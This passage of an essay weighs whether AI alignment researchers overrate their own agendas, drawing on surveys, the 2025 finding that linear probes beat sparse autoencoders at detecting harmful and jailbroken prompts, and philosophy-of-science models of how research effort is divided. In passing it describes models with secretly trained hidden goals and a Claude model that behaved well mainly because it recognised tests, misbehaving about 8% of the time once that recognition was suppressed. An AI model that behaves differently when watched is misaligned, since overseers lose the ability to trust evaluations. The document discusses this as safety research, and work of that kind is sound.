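The panel was 2.4 points more favourable to s-risk work than the readers, but it also said the work was not going well. Only 3 of the 73 readers who answered the second question thought it was going well. At least in this case, researchers could prioritise their own field without believing it was making good progress. One reason they gave was that the field had no clear feedback to show whether it was progressing.

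The 2.4 points are still weak evidence of partiality. S-risk research attracts people who think suffering matters most, so values could explain the gap without any error about facts. The panel also wasn't made up only of specialists. One commenter counted about five of the 14 members who mainly worked on animal welfare or possible AI sentience, and only one who focused on astronomical suffering. The two groups also differed in more than their attachment to s-risks, since the panel was less convinced than the readers that deceptive AI systems could hide from interpretability tools, and most panel members had no obvious stake in that question.

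Answers about marginal spending are also hard to interpret as judgments of progress. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* explained in a note that one question was about where to spend the next dollar between two fields. That is clearer than asking which field is more important, but a field in which almost nobody works may be the best place for the next dollar because it has made so little progress.

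### A survey that could settle the question

A better survey would start with a list of perhaps eight agendas and recruit equal numbers of specialists from each. The outsiders to each agenda would then be specialists in the other seven. General machine learning researchers would be a poor substitute, because many of them know too little about alignment. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 9% of them safety researchers. Of all respondents, 58% had either never heard of scalable oversight or only heard of it. Scalable oversight is the search for ways, such as debate, to supervise AI on tasks that people struggle to check.

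Each respondent would do four things:

1. Say which agenda they work on, for how many years, and which others they have worked on before.
2. Rate their own agenda and five others, chosen at random, for progress over the past year, with the option of answering "don't know".
3. Divide a fixed budget among all eight agendas.
4. Give the probability that particular results will appear by particular dates, for their own agenda and the other five.

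The ratings would give the own-agenda premium. With equal numbers from each agenda, there is a simple way to estimate it:

premium ≈ average of (own agenda's rating − average of the other ratings)

Differences in how generously people rate cancel as before, and differences in merit between agendas roughly cancel too, because each agenda is equally often a respondent's own. If individual ratings vary by about 1 point for reasons unrelated to the premium, each person's gap varies by √(1 + 1/5), or about 1.1 points. With 53 people, the average gap would be accurate to within about 0.3 points. O'Brien and colleagues therefore had enough respondents to detect a premium of half a point, but they didn't ask the questions needed to measure it.

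Measuring how much more highly specialists rate their own agenda would be much harder for each agenda separately. With seven specialists per agenda, the margin of error would be about 0.8 points either way, too wide to tell whether interpretability researchers favored their own agenda more than control researchers did. Asking for years of experience would also help only a little in a single survey, because it would miss people who had already left.

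### Dividing a fixed budget

The budget question would keep a habit of rating everything highly from affecting the answers, because everyone has the same total to divide. Two researchers might each rate all eight agendas 5 out of 5. Asked to divide $80 million, one might give $10 million to each agenda, while the other gives $45 million to her own and $5 million to each of the rest. Only the budgets would show that the second researcher favors her own agenda.

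The question has to make clear whether people are dividing the whole budget or only extra money. Suppose the field spends $50 million a year on interpretability and $2 million on agent foundations, and a researcher thinks the right amounts are $40 million and $6 million. She would give interpretability far more of the whole budget, but she might give all of an extra $1 million to agent foundations. The summit's critic thought that attendees had disagreed about much the same point. Asking both questions would avoid the confusion.

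Even so, a budget doesn't measure progress. A specialist might think that her agenda is the most successful but needs only a few more salaries, while a rival agenda needs expensive computing. She might also use the question to lobby for her own agenda. To guard against lobbying, respondents could divide the money a second time with their own agenda excluded. Funders would then have a ranking of each agenda by outsiders, but it would leave out what specialists know about their own work.

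### Predictions that can turn out wrong

Predictions with terms fixed in advance could show who was mistaken, whereas higher ratings or a larger share of the budget for one's own agenda wouldn't. For debate, the predicted result might be that two leading AI developers report using it to train a released model by the end of 2028. For interpretability, it might be that an independent team uses it to find a hidden goal in a model that outside testing had passed as safe. People from several agendas should agree on the list of results, because specialists choosing their own could pick easy ones.

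Suppose specialists give their own agendas' targets an average chance of 60%, and outsiders give the same targets 35%. If 38% of the targets are met, the specialists were too optimistic and the outsiders were about right. If 58% are met, the specialists knew something the outsiders didn't. Telling these cases apart requires quite a few targets. With 40 independent targets, chance alone could move the success rate by about 15 percentage points either way, and with ten it could move it by about 30. Alignment targets also aren't fully independent, since one surprisingly capable model could help or hurt every agenda at once.

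It would help to ask specialists which of two agendas will reach its target first. Unusually fast progress across the field would make their forecasts for their own agendas look less optimistic than they were, but it wouldn't put every agenda ahead of its rivals. Specialists who consistently overrated their own agenda would expect it to finish first more often than it did.

| Specialists' ratings of their own agenda | Specialists' predictions for it | Likeliest explanation |
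|---|---|---|
| Higher than outsiders' | Too optimistic, and less accurate than outsiders' | Specialists overrate it |
| Higher than outsiders' | More accurate than outsiders' | Specialists know more about it |
| Higher than outsiders' | About the same as outsiders' | The two groups value different things |
| No higher than outsiders' | Too optimistic, but so are outsiders' | The whole field is too optimistic |

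Such a survey would have to be short. AE Studio estimated that its own survey would take 10 to 15 minutes, but one respondent timed it at 30 and another took 20. Only about one in ten of the researchers O'Brien and colleagues invited took part, and the team is considering paying participants next time. The survey would also need to protect respondents' privacy, because a respondent's agenda and years of experience might identify them if only six people work on that agenda. An outside organisation could hold the individual answers and publish only the averages.

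Researchers could start collecting two-year predictions now, and by the end of 2028 they would know whether specialists had forecast their own agendas' results better or worse than outsiders had. The predictions wouldn't show whether an agenda will succeed in aligning systems much more capable than today's.

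## Interpretability researchers' judgements of their own field

Something close to this test has already happened in interpretability, which tries to find out what an AI model computes by studying its internals. In 2023 and 2024, many specialists put their hopes in one method. In 2025, a leading team compared it with a much simpler method on a practical task, and the simpler method did better. The specialists had mostly stated their hopes without probabilities or dates, so we can't score them as forecasts, but we can still compare them with what happened.

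### Splitting a model's activity into readable parts

Companies train a language model on huge amounts of text instead of writing the rules it follows. The result is billions of numbers that produce the model's behaviour but mean nothing to a reader. Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, compared his field to biology in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Training, like evolution, produces complicated things that nobody designed, and researchers then have to work out what the pieces do.

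As a model processes each word, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A concept such as "this request is harmful" often corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular pattern of rises and falls across the list. Models seem to fit millions of concepts into a list of perhaps ten thousand numbers, so the patterns overlap and each number is hard to interpret on its own.

A sparse autoencoder is a method for separating the patterns. It rebuilds the activations as a sum of parts from a large dictionary, often of about 100,000, with only a few parts active at a time. Researchers don't specify which concepts to look for. They read the text that activates each part and guess what it represents. Roughly, training minimises:

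cost = reconstruction error + λ × number of active parts

Reconstruction error is how far the sum of the parts differs from the original activations, and λ sets the penalty for each extra part. The formula doesn't measure how readable the parts are. Researchers hope that parts which are only occasionally active will match concepts people recognise, and many do. In 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a part that matched the Golden Gate Bridge and made it more active in a public demonstration, where the model listed the bridge among the ingredients when someone asked for a spaghetti recipe.

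But the formula can also favour parts that make little sense. Suppose a dictionary has one part for words starting with E and another for the word "elephant". Both are active on "elephant". If the first part changes to "starts with E but isn't 'elephant'", only the second is active on that word, and no information is lost because "elephant" always starts with E. The formula gives the new dictionary a better score, even though it now contains a concept nobody would have chosen.

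### What the specialists hoped for

Two research groups showed in 2023 that sparse autoencoders could find interpretable features in language models, and the method was a craze for most of 2024. In a progress update that year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to "scale sparse autoencoders to larger models" and to do more basic science on the autoencoders. Both goals concern the method itself rather than its uses.

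Nanda told 80,000 Hours that when he entered the field, he originally thought researchers might "understand everything important that is happening in these models". He also thought there was a good chance of failure, which makes it harder to say that he overrated the idea. If someone accurately gives each of ten ambitious projects a 10% chance of success, about nine should fail.

Nanda says he used to see a low chance that interpretability is an incredibly big deal and now sees a high chance that it is a medium one. He isn't sure that he would now put the expected value of joining the field substantially lower. The two views could imply the same expected value. For example, a 5% chance of 100 units of benefit is worth as much on average as a 50% chance of 10.

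Two narrower expectations are easier to check, and neither held up. The team predicted that a classifier built from a few readable parts would cope better with unfamiliar data. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team would also "certainly have predicted" that autoencoders would make it easier to steer a model away from an abstract concept. The remark about steering is a recollection, though, and disappointed people may remember having higher hopes than they did.

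In August 2024, a Stanford interpretability researcher who works on rival techniques wrote that the rush to sparse autoencoders seemed premature because they had no record of practical successes.

### Autoencoders against a simple probe

In a study published in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoders were useful by trying them on a task that people outside interpretability care about, detecting harmful requests from users. Some of the requests came with a jailbreak, which is text designed to make a model comply.

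They trained their classifiers on the activations of a 9-billion-parameter open model as it processed 4,046 prompts, then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some of the test prompts used jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Others only looked harmful, such as one asking the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

The simple baseline was a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples. Probes are much older than mechanistic interpretability and take very little compute to run. Smith and colleagues expected the probe to do well on familiar prompts, since it learns directly from the labels. But a probe uses every activation, so it might pick up on patterns peculiar to the training data. They thought a classifier limited to a few readable parts would be less prone to this, and so might do better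 on new jailbreaks.

| Classifier | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| About 20 autoencoder parts | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the probe |
| One autoencoder part | Could not fit even the training prompts | Worse than the probe, though sometimes close |

The probe's scores range from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect sorting. The 20-part classifier had no advantage where the team had hoped for one.

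One reason is that the autoencoders discarded relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a probe on an autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe's performance dropped by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on new ones.

They also trained the autoencoders further on chat conversations, which closed about half of the gap to the probe. Researchers who compared only the new and old autoencoders would have seen clear progress, even though the new one still performed worse than the probe, a method that anyone could have used years earlier.

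The comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders, because they had helped the team notice early on that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. The team fixed this, which also improved the probe's data. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could uncover such flaws too. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote both studies, so some of the most damaging evidence came from people who had invested heavily in the method.

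Even a perfect autoencoder might not have won, because "harmful intent" may be a fuzzy mixture of many concepts that no short list of parts would capture. An Anthropic researcher objected that the experiment mainly tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts. He thought the result showed a limit of interpretability in general and provided little evidence about autoencoders in particular.

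That objection affects comparisons between agendas, because two specialists could accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether the results were good news for their field. Nanda thinks a linear probe counts as interpretability, in which case one interpretability method outperformed another and the field gained a way to monitor models with little compute. The Anthropic researcher thinks it is ordinary machine learning, which would mean that a method from outside the field outperformed an interpretability method.

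Smith and colleagues wrote that this result alone would not have changed their plans. But other teams had also been disappointed when they used autoencoders to steer models or remove knowledge from them, and the few clear successes were mostly in niche or contrived settings. The team lowered the priority of fundamental research on autoencoders and speculated that the field was "over-invested" in them. It kept them as a tool and said others should continue to work on their flaws.

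### Giving up on full understanding

By the end of 2025 the team had also given up on completely reverse-engineering models and turned to pragmatic interpretability. Its researchers now choose a task on today's models where success would show progress on a safety problem, and try the simplest methods first.

The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had behaved perfectly in the existing alignment tests, partly because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to compute a direction for "this is a test". When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction, despite all the work that had gone into them.

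In his podcast interview with Wiblin, recorded in July 2025, Nanda said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He also said that people should expect mechanistic interpretability to be "disproportionately oversubscribed" compared with other safety work, because its puzzles are so appealing and its teaching materials so good. He mentioned AI control as one of the newer, promising areas with less support for beginners, and advised anyone without a strong preference to choose a more neglected field. He has told some people who asked him for advice to work on something else.

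Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, compared his own field with its rivals and concluded that it was attracting too many people. This is strong evidence against any claim that specialists can't make such comparisons. But he was judging where new researchers should go, and he could still rate interpretability's progress much higher than outsiders would. He also advises people to form their own inside views, and his view that the field is attracting too many people may be unusual among his colleagues.

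The new approach could easily attract the same optimism as the old one. Google DeepMind calls task-focused work "the most neglected and tractable part of interpretability" and says its approach has already proved more promising. Both claims may be true, but choice-driven overoptimism would also lead a team to think well of a direction it had just chosen.

The team has also broadened its scope to include almost anything that helps explain a model or uses its internals, even reading the model's written reasoning. It acknowledges that this is no longer mechanistic interpretability in the usual sense. But if people keep using the old name, the field will get credit for methods its researchers once considered too simple. Hanson's precaution of judging a field by how people defined it years earlier would prevent this.

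### A bubble and its critics

One researcher who moved away from mechanistic interpretability has called it a bubble. He says people in the field drift towards increasingly esoteric problems that make sense within its methods but have little to do with what matters outside it. They consider what each new development in AI implies for interpretability, and look for an interpretability-based solution to each problem. He thinks that people who study sparse autoencoders outside a big company are probably doing work that interests only other interpretability researchers. He recommends talking to people who don't work on interpretability.

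Differential weighting and differential information might lead specialists to get a comparison wrong. In a bubble, they may never make the comparison, because everyone they talk to is trying to improve on the last autoencoder. This account reflects only one person's experience, and people who leave a field may judge it harshly. But people who stayed have noticed something similar. Google DeepMind reports that interpretability researchers, including its own team, have a strong bias towards techniques that are exciting and intellectually satisfying.

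The Stanford researcher who had doubted autoencoders in 2024 later complained that most negative evaluations had little effect until influential insiders agreed with them. Opinion then changed so abruptly that some people dismissed interpretability altogether. He has a stake in this too, because his group had built a benchmark on which autoencoders did badly.

Outsiders can also underrate a field's progress. In 2023 a critic published a long attack on almost every argument for interpretability. He later reviewed his claims and estimated how likely each one was to be right. Sparse autoencoders had worked surprisingly well, and he admitted that he had been "too confident" in dismissing them. Researchers in other fields usually see the published successes and miss the failures, but he had first heard about the idea's failures, from friends who had already tried it.

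He kept some of his criticisms. He still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model, and he put the chance that the field judges its achievements by a lenient standard of its own at 70% to 90%. He seems to have written this around the end of 2024, when some specialists were losing faith in autoencoders even as he, an outsider, was becoming more optimistic about them. The DeepMind team published its disappointing results a few months later.

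The critic had co-founded an organisation to promote a culture of AI safety, and was very confident that this reduced risk more than his previous work had. His dispute with interpretability researchers is therefore partly between specialists in different agendas, and he could be overrating his own agenda just as they could.

### The case for carrying on

Some specialists still defend the ambitious programme. Nanda described their main arguments to 80,000 Hours:

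- **Enough may be possible.** Researchers might come to understand so much of a model that whatever remains doesn't matter. Nanda is more pessimistic, but he regards this as a judgement call.
- **Ambition produces useful tools.** Sparse autoencoders came out of the attempt to understand models completely, and even their critics find some uses for them.
- **It is too early to tell.** A method that loses to probes today could match them in a year and be far better the year after. Nanda finds this hard to falsify, since one can always ask for another year.
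- **Discovery was always the aim.** Nobody can train a probe to find a concept they haven't thought of.

The last argument has the best evidence. In an Anthropic experiment, several teams of researchers tried to find a goal that their colleagues had secretly trained into a model. Most succeeded, and a team with access to a sparse autoencoder was the fastest. Researchers have also used autoencoders successfully to suggest why readers click on some headlines more than others. In both tasks, people don't know in advance what they are looking for. But in the hidden-goal experiment, a simple search of the training data by meaning was also a good alternative.

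The Stanford researcher pointed out that the DeepMind team had given complete reverse-engineering only about four years, when one might expect such an ambitious goal to take forty, or even 400. This is a fair defence of the science, but it is less reassuring for people who want the results before AI systems become much more capable.

Another critic of the pragmatic turn worried that researchers who ask how each project will be useful may miss the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how theirs would be used. He wrote that interpretability and agent foundations were about the only two parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. Many interpretability specialists would probably judge their field less favourably on that point.

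Results from 2026 are mixed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at ICML that year, tested autoencoders on artificial data with known true features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. But another paper from around the same time reported that autoencoders can beat simple methods at steering models, contrary to the Stanford group's benchmark results.

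### Did steady gains hide the comparison?

The history of sparse autoencoders supports the idea that specialists can be distracted by improvements on their own measures. For much of 2024, the DeepMind team measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed a model's activations with a given number of active features. Its designs improved on this measure, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for the method to be useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

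*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* notes that relatively few studies had rigorously compared autoencoders with standard methods, and that most relied on measures such as reconstruction error. These measures can be badly misleading. On the artificial data, an autoencoder could go from explaining 50% of the variation to explaining 71%, which would look like steady progress, and still miss more than nine-tenths of the features it was meant to find.

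However, researchers' greater knowledge of their own work explains this poorly. Interpretability researchers knew about linear probes, which took little compute and which they often used themselves. They could have compared autoencoders with probes in 2023, but mostly didn't because they were comparing new autoencoders with the previous year's. Choosing a different standard of comparison would have helped them more than reading more about other people's work.

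Researchers may also have a legitimate reason to put off such a comparison. Nanda points out that techniques that eventually turn out to be excellent often start out much worse than established ones, which have had years of refinement. Dropping a new method as soon as it loses to an old one could therefore mean abandoning a good one. It is hard to know how long to give a new method, but a team that sets a deadline in advance is less likely to keep extending it. The DeepMind team now aims to find out within two weeks whether a new direction shows any promise.

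Interpretability researchers corrected themselves fairly quickly, with about a year and a half between the first papers that made autoencoders popular and the negative results of early 2025. By comparison, machine learning authors still greatly overestimate their papers' chances at conferences that have rejected most submissions for years. The DeepMind team had also invested heavily in autoencoders. It used about 20 petabytes of storage to make a public collection of them, yet announced its disappointment within a year of the release. If commitment to past work were the main cause of overrating, we would expect the team to have defended the method for longer.

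Interpretability researchers can correct their mistakes unusually easily. Their experiments are often cheap and quick, and they can test an autoencoder against a linear probe on the same task. Researchers in agent foundations have no comparable baseline that could outperform their methods.

The case also compares two methods for much the same job, rather than two agendas. Nobody tested interpretability against debate or control, and it is hard to say what a fair test would look like. Specialists who readily admit that one of their tools has failed may still overrate the agenda it belonged to.

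This case is well documented because the specialists changed their minds in public. If researchers on another agenda never compared their methods with a simple alternative, they would have no negative results to publish, and nobody would write about their mistake. Measuring how common such corrections are would require following a set of agendas chosen in advance, including any whose specialists never report disappointing results.

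## Whether a field gains when researchers overrate their own agendas

Google DeepMind's interpretability team may have given up on fully understanding models too soon. A field whose members quickly drop whatever seems to be losing may throw away good ideas that needed more time. Some philosophers of science have therefore argued that a community can benefit from people who are stubborn, or even wrong, about the merits of their own work. For alignment, the argument would go like this:

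1. Nobody knows which agenda will work.
2. If all researchers followed the best current estimate, they would crowd into one agenda.
3. Researchers who overrate the other agendas keep working on them, so those agendas survive long enough for someone to test them properly.
4. So the field gains if some researchers overrate their own agenda.

### Twenty researchers and two agendas

Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) gives a mathematical version of the first two steps. One of his examples is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no available force could move a continent. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway, and it turned out to be right. Kitcher thinks geology benefited from du Toit's persistence even if it was irrational.

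In the simplest version of the model, an agenda's chance of success depends on how many people work on it:

chance of success = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here n is the number of researchers, p is the chance the agenda would have with unlimited researchers, and k measures how quickly it responds to effort. Each additional researcher helps, but less than the one before. Suppose 20 researchers can work on either agenda A, with a p of 50%, or agenda B, with a p of 30%, and k is 0.2 for both. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two can't both succeed, so their chances add up. With N researchers in total, the best number to put on A is:

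n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k = (4 + 0.51) / 0.4 ≈ 11

| How the researchers choose | On A | On B | Chance that one agenda succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone joins the likelier agenda | 20 | 0 | 49% |
| A planner divides them as well as possible | 11 | 9 | 70% |
| Five overrate B and join it | 15 | 5 | 66% |
| Everyone overrates B and joins it | 0 | 20 | 29% |
| Everyone wants to win a prize | 14 | 6 | 68% |

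Overrating helps the field only if different people overrate different agendas. In the third row, five people make a mistake, and the field's chance of success rises from 49% to 66%. But in the fourth row everyone makes the same mistake, perhaps because B is fashionable, and the field does worse than if nobody had made it.

Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. If ten researchers could realise an agenda's full potential, his formula for this case implies that five would realise half of it and one would realise less than 3%. A lone enthusiast would do almost nothing to keep such an agenda going. Kitcher suggests that laboratory heads can help by taking a whole group with them when they switch methods.

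### Spreading out without anyone being wrong

In the table's last row, all the researchers judge the agendas accurately. They all want the prize for success, and everyone on the winning agenda is equally likely to get it. Once 14 people work on A, a fifteenth would have a better chance of winning the prize by working on B.

Michael Strevens argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that real scientific rewards have a similar effect. Under the priority rule, whoever makes a discovery first gets the credit, and others who were close do not. This gives scientists a reason to avoid crowded research programmes, and Strevens thinks it distributes scientists efficiently across programmes.

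The philosopher Will Fleisher explains in *Rational Endorsement* that Strevens also considers rewarding researchers for how much they raise a project's chance of success. In the example, the twentieth researcher to join A adds 0.2 percentage points to its chance, while the first to join B adds 5.4. Someone who knew this and wanted to help would choose B even though she thought A was more likely to succeed, so the field would get a variety of projects from researchers who compared them accurately.

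Scientists don't always assign credit the way these models assume. Rubin and Schneider's *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* points out that they tend to credit whoever they first hear about. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in a famous proof about quantum mechanics, but few physicists noticed. John Bell found it independently in 1964 and got the credit. Rubin and Schneider argue that the priority rule can therefore favour well-connected scientists and shift the division of research effort away from the best one.

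Another problem is that nobody may ever be able to say who solved alignment first. Researchers can get citations and jobs long before anyone knows whether their agenda works, and a crowded agenda has more people to cite them.

### Stubbornness that wears off

Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, simulated communities of scientists who learn from each other. He found that a community could be more reliable, though slower, when its members knew less about each other's results.

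In 2010 he extended the model. His scientists choose between two methods, one that succeeds 50% of the time and one that succeeds 49.9% of the time. In each round, every scientist makes 1,000 attempts with whichever method she thinks is better, then updates her opinion using her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from. Bad luck can lead everyone to abandon the better method, and then no one collects the results that would reveal the mistake.

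Something like this happened in research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacteria poorly. Most researchers gave up on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it about 30 years later, and they went on to win a Nobel Prize.

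Zollman varied who could see whose results and how firmly the scientists held their initial opinions. For example, after seeing 8 successes in 12 attempts, an open-minded scientist might raise their estimate of a method's success rate from 50% to 60%, and a stubborn one only to 52%. When scientists were open-minded, groups in which each person heard from just two colleagues found the better method more often than groups that shared everything, but when scientists were very stubborn, the groups that shared everything did best. Stubborn scientists who heard little from each other often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds.

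A community therefore needs enough variety to avoid a hasty mistake, but the variety has to end. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* proposes that many things that help groups solve problems work by keeping variety for a time, including people's reluctance to change what they are doing. Zollman's narrower finding about the advantage of sharing fewer results is less secure. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) re-examines his models and finds that this advantage depends on the parameter values chosen.

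The scientists in Zollman's model also aren't partial to their own work. They start with random opinions of both methods and use the one they prefer. Choosing this way makes them overestimate their chosen method on average, but the field benefits from how slowly they change their minds. An alignment researcher could be just as slow to abandon an agenda she had never overrated.

### Copying whatever looks best

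Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, used 2,301 simulations to study scientists who build on the theories that look most successful. Each simulation has 20 to 200 artificial scientists investigating an invented world. The scientists collect data, fit a small neural network to it as their theory, and sometimes copy parts of a colleague's theory. They can check a theory only against the data they have, but Louis and Dubova can also test it against the invented world and measure how much the scientists overrate it.

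The scientists overrated their theories whether or not they copied each other, and did so more when the world was more complicated. When they more strongly preferred to copy apparent success, the worst quarter of theories improved (a correlation of 0.36), the best quarter declined (−0.57), and the average got very slightly worse. Copying eliminated bad theories but also made the theories more alike, so the scientists were less likely to find an outstanding one.

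Louis and Dubova then searched for the settings that made theories look most successful. Compared with random settings, the ones they found ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success but only the 32nd for actual success.

These results support the idea that a field does worse when everyone follows the theory that appears to be ahead, but they don't show that overrating prevents this. All the communities overrated their theories, and the scientists still converged when they copied apparent success, because theories that fitted the existing data too closely attracted imitators. In alignment, specialists who overrate a neglected agenda may keep it going, but those who persuade everyone else to overrate a popular one will draw people away from the alternatives.

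The model also greatly simplifies real science. Each scientist can hold only one theory, and everyone in a simulation follows the same copying strategy, so Louis and Dubova couldn't test whether a few stubborn scientists would help. They accept that the results depend heavily on the structure of the simulated world.

They expect copying to do the most harm when a field depends on its best solutions, and less when avoiding bad ones matters more. Alignment could be either kind of field. If one excellent method would be enough, researchers should protect unusual agendas. But if developers will use whatever methods are available, eliminating the bad ones may matter just as much.

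### Does alignment need overrating?

Nobody knows which alignment agenda will work. Researchers know more about the methods within an agenda because they can sometimes compare two on the same task, as they did with autoencoders and probes. Not knowing what will work is therefore a weaker excuse for overrating a method that has lost several of these comparisons.

Researchers have different skills, worry about different risks, and are spread over dozens of agendas, so they clearly don't all follow the same estimate of which agenda is best. The fear that everyone will crowd into one is therefore only partly justified. Still, researchers overrating their own work may have contributed to the craze for sparse autoencoders and to the crowding that Nanda sees in interpretability.

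It is doubtful that overrating protects the agendas that need protection. Differential weighting would encourage researchers when most agendas are doing well and they have little reason to leave, and discourage them when most are stuck and their own agenda most needs patience. Choice-driven overoptimism is more useful, because people who misjudge agendas in different ways join different ones, whether or not the work is going well.

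Alignment may also have less time than ulcer research had. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that mechanisms that keep a field varied can do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works. If AI developers build much more capable systems within a few years, a method that researchers accept ten years late may be useless.

Kitcher's model gives a rough idea of how the time available affects the best division of researchers. Suppose k is proportional to that time. With an eighth of the time, kN falls from 4 to 0.5, just below the gap of 0.51 between the two agendas (ln p₁ − ln p₂). The best plan then puts all 20 researchers on A, because moving even one to B would lower the field's chance of success. A less extreme deadline could instead favor dividing them, since a field with only five years may have to try both agendas at once rather than wait to see whether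 A fails, as it could with decades to spare.

### Working on an agenda without believing in it

Fleisher proposes a way for researchers to stick with a theory without overestimating how likely it is to be true. In his example, an entomologist called Ellie studies a brightly coloured moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is poisonous. Ellie thinks this theory is more likely to be right, but hardly anyone is testing the rival theory that the moths use their colours to signal to each other, so she takes it up. At work she defends the rival theory, plans her research around it and sometimes says that it is true. Outside work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

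Fleisher calls this attitude endorsement. People who endorse a theory argue for it, reason from it and stick with it despite contrary evidence, because they think this will help the field. Fleisher argues that it can be rational to endorse a theory one thinks is probably false, as long as one doesn't know that it is false, even though it would be irrational to believe it. Fleisher thus separates what makes for good research from what is most likely to be true, as Shah does in arguing for having one's own model of a problem.

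Kitcher considered separating the theory a researcher believes from the one they work on, but he saw a difficulty in that people who only want to reach the truth themselves should work on the theory they think is most likely. Ellie's choice makes sense because she cares about what entomologists as a group will find out.

One objection is that Ellie may not work as hard as a true believer. Fleisher replies that researchers can take their own enthusiasm into account when they choose what to endorse. His formal version also gives a theory extra value once a researcher has endorsed it, so that the researcher won't drop it at the first setback. This describes how a rational researcher would behave, but it doesn't show that real people can spend ten years on an agenda they think will probably fail. The extra value also makes it harder to say when they should stop.

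The philosopher Elizabeth Jackson finds endorsement "spineless", because someone could defend a theory in a talk and then admit over drinks to being only 40% confident in it. Fleisher replies in *A Defense of Endorsement* that endorsement is sturdier than belief, because people can go on endorsing a theory for the good of the field even when strong contrary evidence should make them stop believing it.

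Other critics think it is insincere to assert what one doesn't believe. Fleisher says nobody is deceived if everyone understands that researchers act as advocates on controversial questions. He makes an exception for reports of evidence, such as experimental results, which readers should be able to take at face value. He concedes that outsiders may sometimes be confused, but thinks vigorous debate is worth that risk.

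Mistaking endorsement for belief could do more harm in alignment than in the study of moths, because funders, students and developers may all read the same post, and some will act on it. Fleisher says people should follow their beliefs when they bet, do engineering or give policy advice, and keep endorsement for research. A grant application is partly research and partly advice about how to spend money. Since the funder will act on it, the applicant should say how likely she believes her agenda is to succeed, even if she spends the rest of the application arguing for it.

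### Who needs an accurate comparison?

A debate researcher doesn't need to know whether debate has made more progress than control to choose her next experiment. Overrating debate might even help her keep working through a year of poor results. She does need to compare progress when she considers changing agendas, but she should also consider how crowded each agenda is and how useful her skills would be there.

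Newcomers have fewer skills tied to one agenda, so they have more to gain from a good comparison of agendas. In the example, the first person on B adds more than 25 times as much as the twentieth person on A. A student who asks only which agenda is more promising will join A, even though they would add more on B. This could happen even if specialists on A answer the student honestly and accurately.

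Funders need to compare agendas too, but a rough comparison may be enough if they spread their money. If a funder ranks A and B in the wrong order and supports 11 people on the worse agenda and 9 on the better one, the chance of success falls by only about one percentage point. But if the funder thinks B has a 2% chance instead of 30%, and so puts 18 people on A, the chance of success falls from 70% to 59%. Advisers who dismiss the alternatives could therefore do this funder much more harm than advisers who slightly overrate their own agenda.

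An AI developer deciding which method to rely on before releasing a powerful system has the least room for error. If a funder backs the wrong agenda, others in its portfolio may still succeed, but a developer that relies on the wrong method gets no protection from a better one it didn't use. The developer could combine several methods, but it would still need to know how far to trust each one, and researchers who have spent years publicly defending a method may find that hard to judge.
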